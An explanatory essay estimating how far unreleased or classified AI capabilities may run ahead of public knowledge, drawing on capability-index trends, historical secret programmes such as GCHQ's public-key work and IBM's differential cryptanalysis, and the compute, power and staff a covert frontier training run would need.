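# Judging how advanced AI really is from public statements, when some capabilities are secret

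## What does it mean for public knowledge to lag behind the technology?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI that outsiders know about. They train each new model in private, test and use it themselves, and sell access to it some time later. Governments buy these models, may build their own, and keep some of what they know secret by law. The most capable AI in existence may therefore not be the most capable AI that is publicly known. The *frontier* means the most capable systems anywhere at a given time, whether or not they are publicly known. The *public frontier* means the most capable systems whose abilities are on the public record.

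People outside the field tend to ask more bluntly whether there is AI somewhere far beyond what the public sees. A single answer would be misleading, because companies and states keep secrets for different reasons and for different lengths of time, and leave different traces.

### Company secrets and state secrets

Companies usually keep a model private because it is unfinished or because rivals would benefit from knowing about it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) explains that disclosing how a developer divides its computing power can reveal its research strategy, and that disclosure may alert competitors to a new training run well before the resulting model goes on sale.

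METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this kind of secrecy when it reviewed Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models and access to staff, but kept the right to black out non-public information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic could later change its mind about these reasons.

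Companies usually keep a model secret only for a time, because it earns nothing from customers until they can use it. That could change. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company whose models can automate AI research has a motive to cut back on outside sales and extend its lead. They expect a growing number of the best systems to stay in-house, possibly for as long as they are in use.

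State secrecy rests on classification. In the United States, an authorised official marks information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much its disclosure could harm national security. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it, and leaking it can be a crime. Records of lasting value normally open after 25 years, though agencies can exempt some for longer. Executive Order 13526 of 2009 also requires that the information belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. A company's unreleased model does not meet that condition just because the company keeps it secret, but something the company builds for an agency under a classified contract does. A few statutes also cover private work. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, for instance, lets the government block publication of a private inventor's patent application.

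### The life of a model

In the first stage, called pretraining, the developer trains a new model for weeks or months on an enormous body of text and other data, until it becomes good at predicting that data. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions, write software and work through long problems. By this point the developer may have several usable versions, and staff can start working with them.

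Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems for real work, such as writing code or producing training data for the next model. Stix and colleagues apply the term only to systems that nobody outside the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues object that this excludes models that do sensitive work inside the company while also being available to customers. The broader definition is more convenient for questions of timing, because a company's staff keep using a model after it goes on sale.

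The developer also tests what the model can do and how dangerous it is, sometimes with help from outside evaluators. It may then announce the model, often with a system card, a document reporting the model's tests, abilities and risks. Some models then go through a restricted release to selected outside organisations only, such as cyber defenders or government agencies. The last step is public release, which may never happen.

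In practice, development and internal use overlap. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of development. The released model may also differ from the one staff had. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on an Anthropic system card, notes that METR tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2, and that this version was stronger at AI research than the released one. An outsider who measures the released model can therefore underestimate what the company had months earlier.

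### Two lags

The *disclosure lag* is the time from when a capability first exists inside an organisation to when the public learns of it. The *release lag* starts at the same point and ends when the public can use the capability.

A hypothetical model, Heron, finishes training on 1 March, and staff start using it the following week. On 1 May the company publishes a system card with Heron's test scores and gives forty security firms access. Everyone else gets access the following 1 January. Heron's disclosure lag is two months and its release lag is ten. Heron is undisclosed in March and April, then well documented but unreleased from May to December. If the company had said nothing until January, both lags would have been ten months.

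The starting date for measuring the lag is partly a convention, since abilities build up during training and may go unnoticed until a test reveals them. The end of a training run is a workable choice. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's report gives such dates for three unreleased Anthropic models.

### From months to ability

A lag in months does not tell anyone how much better the hidden model is. The *capability gap* does: it is the difference in measured ability between the best unreleased and the best released model on the same date. Unfortunately outsiders can rarely measure it. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, and so, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out, independent testers could not evaluate it. What they can do is estimate:

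capability gap ≈ release lag × rate of progress

With the disclosure lag in place of the release lag, the same multiplication estimates how much progress the public has not yet heard about.

The rate needs a scale, and the most convenient one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research institute Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, or standard tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the statistical approach behind it, which borrows from educational testing, where students who sat different exams still need comparable marks. The current formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is:

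expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits all three quantities together using only the scores, not release dates or computing power, and then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Only differences between models' ECIs are meaningful.

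Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). At that rate, a two-month lag amounts to about 2.3 points and a ten-month lag to about 12. The actual gap between two models released ten months apart is similar. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

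How much 12 points matters depends on the test. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a steep slope (0.21). By Epoch AI's formula, a model that scores 20% there would reach about 29% with two months' progress and about 74% with ten. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, the same model would rise from 20% to 23% with two months' progress and 39% with ten. According to Epoch, 5 points on the index corresponded roughly, at its launch, to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. If that still held, two months would lengthen the horizon by about 40%, and ten months would multiply it by five.

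The smaller lag, about two months, is very hard to detect from the scores. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about 3 points either side of its central score, more than two months of progress. Epoch's trend line is also imprecise, with a 90% range of 162 to 171 for a new record-setting model in early September 2026. If a company had held back such a model for two months, its score would not have revealed the delay. A ten-month delay would be much easier to notice, at least for someone who knew when training had ended.

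Converting months of lag into points is also imprecise because progress comes in jumps. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, four months would equal only 4.7 points. A lag that spans a large release probably covers more points than the yearly rate predicts, and the average lag in months need not match the average gap in points anyway. It seems wise to treat any converted gap as accurate only to within a factor of two.

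When AI improves faster, a lag of the same length hides more progress. Epoch AI estimates that the older, non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year and reasoning models by 14. A separate Epoch AI analysis, which includes earlier models and puts the break at April 2024, found that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The pace may be higher still inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, METR found that since October 2025 the company's models, including unreleased ones, had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate on Anthropic's own version of the index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

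| Rate of progress | Progress in two months | Progress in ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year (Epoch AI, non-reasoning models) | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 14 points a year (Epoch AI, since September 2024) | 2.3 | 11.7 |
| 27 points a year (14 × 1.9, an illustration only) | 4.4 | 22.2 |

The last row is hypothetical, because Anthropic's index is different from Epoch's, and METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with the whole industry. But the row points to a weakness in the method, which is that Epoch's rate comes from models that are already public. If every model waits the same length of time before release, the public rate equals the internal rate from a few months earlier. So if work inside the companies is accelerating, the public rate is out of date and the estimated gap is too small.

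There is some evidence that public knowledge lags behind the technology. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR said its own figure of 1.9 was higher because it had data from unreleased models, according to Infobae. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI). He writes that the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well inside METR's uncertainty interval, so the two figures alone are not enough to settle the question. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have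 been unusually slow.

Epoch AI warns that a specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. This matters most for governments, where a secret system might do one thing, such as breaking into networks, and little else. High scores do not guarantee useful work either. In November 2026 Epoch staff gave six models real tasks from their own jobs, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of them, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

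### Three claims about what is hidden

The boldest claim is that governments are decades ahead. The index is little help in testing this, because classified programmes do not publish benchmark scores. Even a one-decade lead would be 140 points at 14 points a year, nearly four times the distance between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and nobody knows whether the scale is meaningful that far out. The claim has to be judged on other evidence, such as how far ahead secret programmes were in the past, and whether a state could hide the chips, electricity and people that a frontier model needs.

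A more modest claim is that companies are months ahead of the public. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi, says AI companies have internal models more powerful than anything the public can use. METR's access to Anthropic makes this hard to deny for at least that company. It is still unclear how many months ahead the companies are, and whether other developers also have stronger internal models.

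Sceptics reply that little exists beyond what is public. They and Wildeford may be describing different lags, one in what the public knows and the other in what it can use, which would explain why their claims seem to conflict. In Heron's case, hardly anyone could use the company's best model from May to December, even though its performance had been published.

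## How far ahead were secret programmes in the past?

Secret programmes have made important discoveries years before the outside world did, and some of those discoveries stayed secret for more than twenty years. People who believe that governments are decades ahead in AI often cite these cases, but they often quote the wrong number of years.

An agency's lead can be measured from its own discovery to the date an outsider published the same one, because the public then had the capability too, even if it credited the wrong people. The agency's own admission may come much later. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, waited almost 28 years to admit that it had invented public-key cryptography, but its lead over academics had lasted only three to six and a half years, depending on what counts as the invention.

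| Capability | First secret achievement | First public equivalent | Official admission | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption, in principle | January 1970, GCHQ | June 1976 | December 1997 | 6.4 |
| A practical public-key cipher | November 1973, GCHQ | April 1977 | December 1997 | 3.4 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier, IBM | 1990 | 1994, by one of IBM's designers | about 16 |
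| Stealth combat aircraft (F-117) | June 1981, US Air Force | none before the admission | November 1988 | 7.4 |
| Nuclear chain reaction | December 1942, Manhattan Project | none before the admission | August 1945 | 2.7 |

For the last two rows, the lead runs to the date of the admission.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, and supplying keys to every unit was difficult for the armed forces. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, assumed like everyone else that this was unavoidable. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report by an unnamed author, as he recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, which he wrote in 1987. The report proposed that the person receiving a phone call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver could subtract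 it because he knew what he had added. The two parties needed no shared key, because the receiver took part in the encryption.

Ellis wondered in bed one night whether written messages could work the same way, and within minutes he had a proof that they could. In his January 1970 report, he imagined three enormous look-up tables, which an eavesdropper is free to copy. The receiver picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the sender the result. The sender uses that result and the second table to scramble the message. The third table unscrambles it, but only for someone who knows the original random number. If the tables are big and random enough, nobody can work backwards to find that number. Ellis had shown that such a system could exist, but the tables were far too big to build.

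Clifford Cocks, a colleague with a better grasp of number theory, found a practical version in November 1973. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends only their product, N. The sender turns a message M into

C = M^N mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Undoing this takes knowledge of P and Q, and for large primes nobody had a fast way of recovering them from N.

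For example, if P is 5 and Q is 7, then N is 35, and the message 2 is encrypted as 2^35 mod 35, which is 18. To decrypt it, the receiver finds a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by P and then divided by Q − 1. That number is 5, since 5 × 5 = 25 and 25 mod 6 = 1. The receiver then calculates 18^5 mod 7, which gives 2, the original message. For larger messages, the receiver repeats the calculation with P and Q swapped and combines the two results.

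In April 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described RSA, a cipher almost the same as Cocks's. Ellis considered the differences superficial and regarded Cocks's version as a special case of RSA.

The third GCHQ inventor, Malcolm Williamson, devised a method by which two people each send the other one number and end up with the same secret key. His documented lead is only three months. Williamson's internal report is dated August 1976, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the method that November. They had already presented the general idea of public-key cryptography at a conference two months before Williamson's report. Ellis insists that Williamson thought of the method long before he wrote it up, and that may well be true.

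GCHQ also did little with its head start. In December 1977, Ellis wrote internally that the agency was still considering possible applications. The agency was not ahead in everything, either. Ellis admits that his colleagues had not anticipated the public schemes based on the knapsack problem (finding which items from a list add up to a given total), although those schemes turned out to be weak.

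Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) dates the release of Ellis's account to 1 December 1997, a few days after his death. By 16 December the news had reached a cryptographers' mailing list, where Gutmann (1997) passed on the link in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973*. The claim rests mainly on GCHQ's own papers, but Diffie, who had the most reason to dispute it, accepted it as a case of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. In 2016 GCHQ's director published two of Ellis's 1970 papers to accompany a speech at MIT, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*.

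### An attack that IBM kept quiet

The longest lead in the table belongs to a company working with an intelligence agency. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages that cash machines send to a central computer. IBM designed one with technical advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the US government adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons behind its design.

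By 1974, the IBM team designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES) knew a powerful way of breaking ciphers and had strengthened DES against it. IBM called the method the "T attack" internally, and it later became known publicly as differential cryptanalysis. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the team, disclosed this in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. Many people had suspected nearly the reverse, that DES contained a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read everyone's messages.

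The attacker gets a machine to encrypt two messages that differ in known positions, and then follows the difference instead of the messages. DES mixes message bits with key bits by an operation called XOR (⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. For two messages a and b and a key k,

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

so the key drops out, and the attacker knows the difference between the two mixed messages without knowing the key. The mixed bits then enter eight small tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. A given input difference can arise from 32 pairs of inputs. If the 16 possible output differences were equally common, each would come up for two of those pairs. In one S-box, however, a certain input difference produces the same output difference for eight of the 32 pairs. An attacker who strings together enough of these likely differences over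 the 16 rounds of DES can work out bits of the key.

IBM's designers set the maximum at eight in 32 and arranged the S-boxes so that any such chain has to pass through many of them. Each S-box cuts the chain's probability to a quarter or less, which makes the attack impractical. Coppersmith cites an estimate that breaking DES this way takes about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, all encrypted on the target's own machine.

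IBM did not publish the technique. Coppersmith writes that, after talks with the NSA, IBM kept the reasons for the design secret because disclosing them would have revealed the attack, and the United States would have lost its advantage over other countries in cryptography. Outside researchers did not catch up until about 1990. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988, Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, shortly before several papers by Eli Biham and Shamir. When Biham and Shamir (1993) wrote *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, DES had withstood every attack in the open literature for well over a decade.

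Anyone can check Coppersmith's account against DES itself, which matters because he was defending his own work. Researchers had already recovered several of the design rules by studying the published S-boxes. He does not say when the NSA first knew of the attack, so its lead may have been longer than 16 years.

The public therefore had some evidence of the secret knowledge throughout that time. People noticed that the designers were hiding something but guessed wrongly what it was. They did have reason to distrust the NSA. An account of DES that SolarSPELL reproduces says the agency pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, with 56 as the compromise. Each bit removed halves the work of trying every key.

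### Stealth aircraft and the atomic bomb

Aircraft are harder to hide than ciphers, but the US Air Force kept the F-117 secret for seven years after its first flight in June 1981. The plane's flat, angled panels scatter radar waves away from the radar that sent them. It was in service by 1983, and the Air Force admitted that it existed in November 1988. The general idea was already public, because the government had announced in 1980 that it could build aircraft that were hard to detect. Lockheed's engineers also relied on mathematics that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published openly in 1962.

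The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, is the best evidence that a state can hide a vast industrial effort. When President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, he said that the project had cost two billion dollars and employed 125,000 people at the peak of construction, and that few of them knew what they had been producing. The project had kept the first controlled chain reaction, achieved in December 1942, secret for two years and eight months, but it had tested its first bomb only three weeks before Hiroshima. The war made secrecy much easier, because the government could censor the press and direct workers and materials as it liked.

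The atomic bomb project was kept secret from the American public much more successfully than from the Soviet Union. *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Дьяков and Гуревич, 2013), a history of the Leningrad institute where Soviet nuclear physics began, says that by October 1941 Soviet intelligence had one of the two reports of the Maud Committee, the British panel that judged a bomb feasible. Soviet spies in America later tried to obtain the methods of enriching uranium, according to *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II*.

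At least one Soviet physicist reached the same conclusion without any spies. In 1939 a group of physicists in the United States, of whom Leo Szilard was the most insistent, had tried to stop colleagues from publishing on nuclear fission. Most scientists found this repugnant. According to Physics Today (1976), even the most conscientious commonly believed that secrecy would corrupt science as well as slow it. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), the American government's history of the project, recounts that the leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused and publication continued for about another year. In April 1940 Gregory Breit proposed a committee to censor American journals. Papers on uranium disappeared from the open literature around the middle of that year.

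In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov reported the spontaneous fission of uranium in an American journal, *Physical Review*. Two years later, while serving in the Soviet military, he looked through American journals and found no new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to The New York Review of Books' review of a history by David Holloway.

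Flerov correctly inferred from the silence that there was something to hide, but he could not tell how far the work had got. The silence had begun in 1940, when the American effort was still tiny, and the first chain reaction was still eight months away when he wrote. The letter's importance is also uncertain. According to The New York Review of Books, it is not clear that the letter would have made a difference by itself, since Stalin's government also had the spies' reports. Дьяков and Гуревич write that nobody has established what became of the originals.

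Much of this physics became public soon after the war. By 1946 the US Army was asking to release whatever it safely could (APS News, 2024). Cryptographic work stayed secret far longer, because a cipher or a method of attack can remain useful for decades if nobody knows about it.

### The secrets that nobody has told

The table includes only secrets that someone has revealed, so the average of its last column is not a reliable estimate of the typical government lead. Ellis explains that agencies normally allow disclosure only when it is clear that they have nothing more to gain from secrecy. A technique that an agency still finds useful will therefore be missing from the table, however old it is, and its lead could be longer than any of those listed.

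The historical record also tends to overstate the lead of secret programmes, because agencies have little reason to publicise projects that failed or trailed behind the universities, and journalists have little reason to write about them. Suppose an agency ran twenty secret research projects, of which two got ten years ahead and eighteen never got ahead. The true average lead is one year. If the agency later discloses both successes and one of the failures, the average lead among the disclosed projects will be nearly seven years.

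Outsiders can't tell which bias is stronger. The cases show that leads of several years have happened, and that at least one lasted about 16 years. They don't show how often this happens, and other leads may have been longer.

### Imagining a lead that was not there

Outsiders can also overestimate secret programmes. In the 1950s the Soviet Union was so closed that American intelligence twice credited it with far more weapons than it had.

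In 1955 the Soviet Air Force flew its new long-range bomber, the Bison, over a reviewing stand in Moscow. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that ten aircraft, probably all that existed, appear to have gone round several times in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20 and inferred a fleet of up to 40. In March 1956 the American intelligence agencies jointly forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 Bisons and 300 of another bomber, the Bear, by mid-1959. It built fewer than 100 Bisons in all and kept about 100 Bears in its long-range force. The agencies had warned that the evidence was incomplete and that they were partly guessing what Soviet leaders would think they needed.

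The missile gap was worse. In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country was mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, compare the agencies' forecast of February 1960 with the numbers that analysts later established:

| Date | Actual launchers | Launchers forecast by most agencies | Launchers forecast by the Air Force |
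|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The forecasters had based it on what one or two missile factories could produce, and they did not know that the Soviet leadership had decided to build very few of its clumsy first missile. There were signs of this at the time. An expert panel had expected 30 to 40 Soviet test flights by the summer of 1959, but there had been only 25. As of February 1960, the CIA's own missile analysts had not identified a single launch site. They could easily attribute that to poor coverage of a huge country, and coverage was in fact poor.

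In September 1961, better intelligence, including photographs, led the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). This was still too high, and the Air Force, which needed funding for its own bombers and missiles, argued for about 50. But the agencies' new forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 was accurate, as the actual number was 91.

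Anyone who estimates a hidden AI programme from the chips, electricity or money a government could put into it risks the same mistake. Those resources set only an upper limit, which can be far above what the government has built. Officials' boasts are also unreliable, since a country may want its rivals to think it is ahead.

### Which conditions hold for AI?

The long leads in cryptography depended on circumstances that were unusual even then, and AI shares only some of them.

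Ellis points out that most scientists want to be the first to publish, whereas a cryptographer's work is worth most when adversaries know least about it. For most of the twentieth century, states were almost the only serious customers for strong ciphers. That began to change when banks needed encryption, and academics started to catch up in the same decade, probably not by coincidence. By contrast, AI has been a commercial product since the start of its present boom. Governments buy it and agencies such as the NSA use it, but they are only a few of its many customers.

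Agencies could also hire a large share of skilled cryptographers, because hardly anyone else would pay them to do cryptography. In AI, the companies get first choice of researchers. A government could try to draft those researchers, as the United States gathered its physicists during the Second World War, but hundreds of well-known people disappearing from public view would be at least as noticeable as the missing papers were to Flerov.

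The secret work in cryptography was also small in scale. Ellis needed a few minutes and no equipment, and Coppersmith names ten developers of DES, including himself. Some AI research is like this. A small team might find a much better way of training models, or adapt an existing model to a narrow job such as breaking into networks, and say nothing for years. In codebreaking, a small secret advance can still be very valuable, which is one reason to take an interest in the NSA's encryption warning of December 2026. Building a general-purpose frontier model is closer in scale to the Manhattan Project than to anything at GCHQ.

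The incentive to publish is the hardest condition to judge. IBM lost nothing by keeping the T attack secret, because it was selling a cipher rather than a way to break one. AI companies earn money by letting people use their models, and users soon find out what a model can do. But the companies gain much less from explaining how they built it, so a method could stay secret much longer than a model. If the best systems become more valuable inside a company than on sale, as Stix and colleagues expect, companies would have less commercial reason to reveal even the models.

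So a long government lead in a particular technique is believable, though secrecy makes it hard to confirm. For a long lead in general-purpose AI, a government would have to succeed without most of the advantages that GCHQ and the NSA once had. It would also have to hide an industrial project in peacetime from rivals who now have satellites.

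## Could a frontier model be trained in secret?

The size of a secret training project would depend mainly on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The largest estimate Epoch AI had published by September 2025 was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released that July. With a few assumptions, this number gives a rough idea of the chips, electricity and money a secret run would need.

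### The size of one run

Suppose a government trains on Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. At the 16-bit precision common in training, an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume that only 40% of this is useful work, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Then

5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds

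A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so it would take about 160,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run needs 225 MW. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $700 million.

These assumptions are close to what real clusters need. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimate that xAI's Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed 300 MW for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kW each. They estimate its hardware cost at $7 billion, so 160,000 chips would cost about $5.6 billion at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, including land and buildings, which gives about $6.8 billion for the 160,000-chip cluster.

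The United States reported spending about $106 billion on intelligence in 2024. Renting the chips would cost less than 1% of that. Building a dedicated site would cost about 6%, spread over several years. Money is therefore a weak obstacle for the American government, though not for most other governments.

This run also needs modest power by current standards. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre in September 2026, could supply about 946 MW to its computers, over four times as much. By November the site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

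The number of operations is the least certain part of the calculation. Epoch AI marks its Grok 4 figure as speculative. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch had little evidence beyond Anthropic's comment that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and the top of its estimated range is nine times the bottom. The table applies the same assumptions (90 days, H100s) to other estimates.

| Training run | FLOP | Chips | Power | Rental cost |
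|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1,900 | 3 MW | $8 million |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (Epoch AI, speculative) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 21,000 | 30 MW | $90 million |
| Grok 4, July 2025 (Epoch AI, speculative) | 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 | 225 MW | $0.7 billion |
| Largest models of 2026 (unofficial estimate) | 1.3 × 10^27 | 420,000 | 585 MW | $1.8 billion |
| Grok 4 plus a year of growth at the usual rate | 2.5 × 10^27 | 800,000 | 1,125 MW | $3.5 billion |

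GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and has a slightly higher ECI, yet by Epoch's estimates it took about an eighth of the compute to train. A frontier model in 2025 may therefore have needed much less compute than Grok 4 used.

Frontier models in 2026 may well need more. The unofficial estimate in the table comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, and he thinks the model is probably Claude Mythos 5. The last row follows the fivefold yearly increase that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, although in July 2026 Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to need more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

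Newer chips would reduce the power needed. Epoch's figures imply that Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s and uses about 0.8 kW per H100 equivalent. With chips that efficient, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 130 MW, and the run in the last row about 650 MW.

A secret programme would also need compute for more than the final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not the final training of models. An agency could use the results of published experiments, but it would have to run its own to get ahead of the companies.

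### Would chips, power or staff be harder to get?

An American agency could probably get the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts that at 10% to 15% of the world's supply, so 160,000 chips would be about 1% of it. The five leading developers together probably used less than half, and many other owners could sell or rent chips to a government.

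A buyer can get large numbers of AI chips even when the United States is trying to stop it. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled in more than 100,000 in 2024. But a programme has to keep buying chips to stay at the frontier, which is a serious problem for China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that importing three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028.

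Power is harder to arrange quickly. A site drawing 225 MW uses as much electricity as nearly 190,000 households, so the local utility would know about it. A government could avoid the grid by generating its own electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so covert generation on this scale may be possible.

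A longer run would also need less power. Epoch AI estimates that training for more than about nine months is inefficient, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods will finish first. Over nine months, the run in the example would take about 54,000 chips and 75 MW. This would delay the model by six months, or about 7 ECI points at the recent rate of progress.

Skilled staff are probably the scarcest of the three. Few people outside the companies have kept more than 100,000 chips working together for months. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a state could hide a training run under the sea on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and finds that the main obstacle is the hands-on maintenance such runs need. The hundreds of cleared specialists involved could also leak the secret. The Manhattan Project had to keep far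 more people quiet, but wartime censorship helped. Job adverts can show that an agency wants such people, but not whether it has found them. Statements by NSA officials about what they lack are better evidence.

A government could avoid most of these problems by paying an AI company to train the model with its own staff and chips. Then the company would know at least as much about the model as the government did.

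### How outsiders find data centres

Epoch AI's researchers search news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases for data centres, then study satellite images. After reading that Amazon had sites in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they already knew of in Indiana.

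From above, an AI data centre can look much like a warehouse, except for the equipment around it. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling units usually stand outside the building or on its roof, where their fans are visible. Diesel generators stand in rows alongside, and a substation nearby connects the site to the grid. Epoch estimates the cooling capacity of each unit from its type, its size and its fans, and then calculates the electricity available to the computers:

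IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lights. One building at Google's Omaha data centre has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, which gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow that corresponds to a cooling capacity of about 212 MW.

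Most estimates are less exact. Epoch says that 80% of the time its figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it put at 225 MW would probably have between 160 and 315 MW. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. Epoch at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

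In the United States, local permits provide a useful check. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators. The permit gives their number and capacity, and many local governments put these documents online. A classified site could probably keep its documents out of public view, and analysts would then have to rely more on satellite images.

Outside researchers can learn quite a lot about a data centre, even in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. The researchers judged that one building was running in May 2026 because it looked complete, cars were parked outside, and some of the fans had left coloured smears in the satellite image, which suggested they were turning. For another building, they relied on a local government notice. They estimated the whole site's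 power at 170 MW and its computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. In theory, a training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy the whole site for about six months. The site was not secret, though, since Huawei had announced it and held a ceremony when work began.

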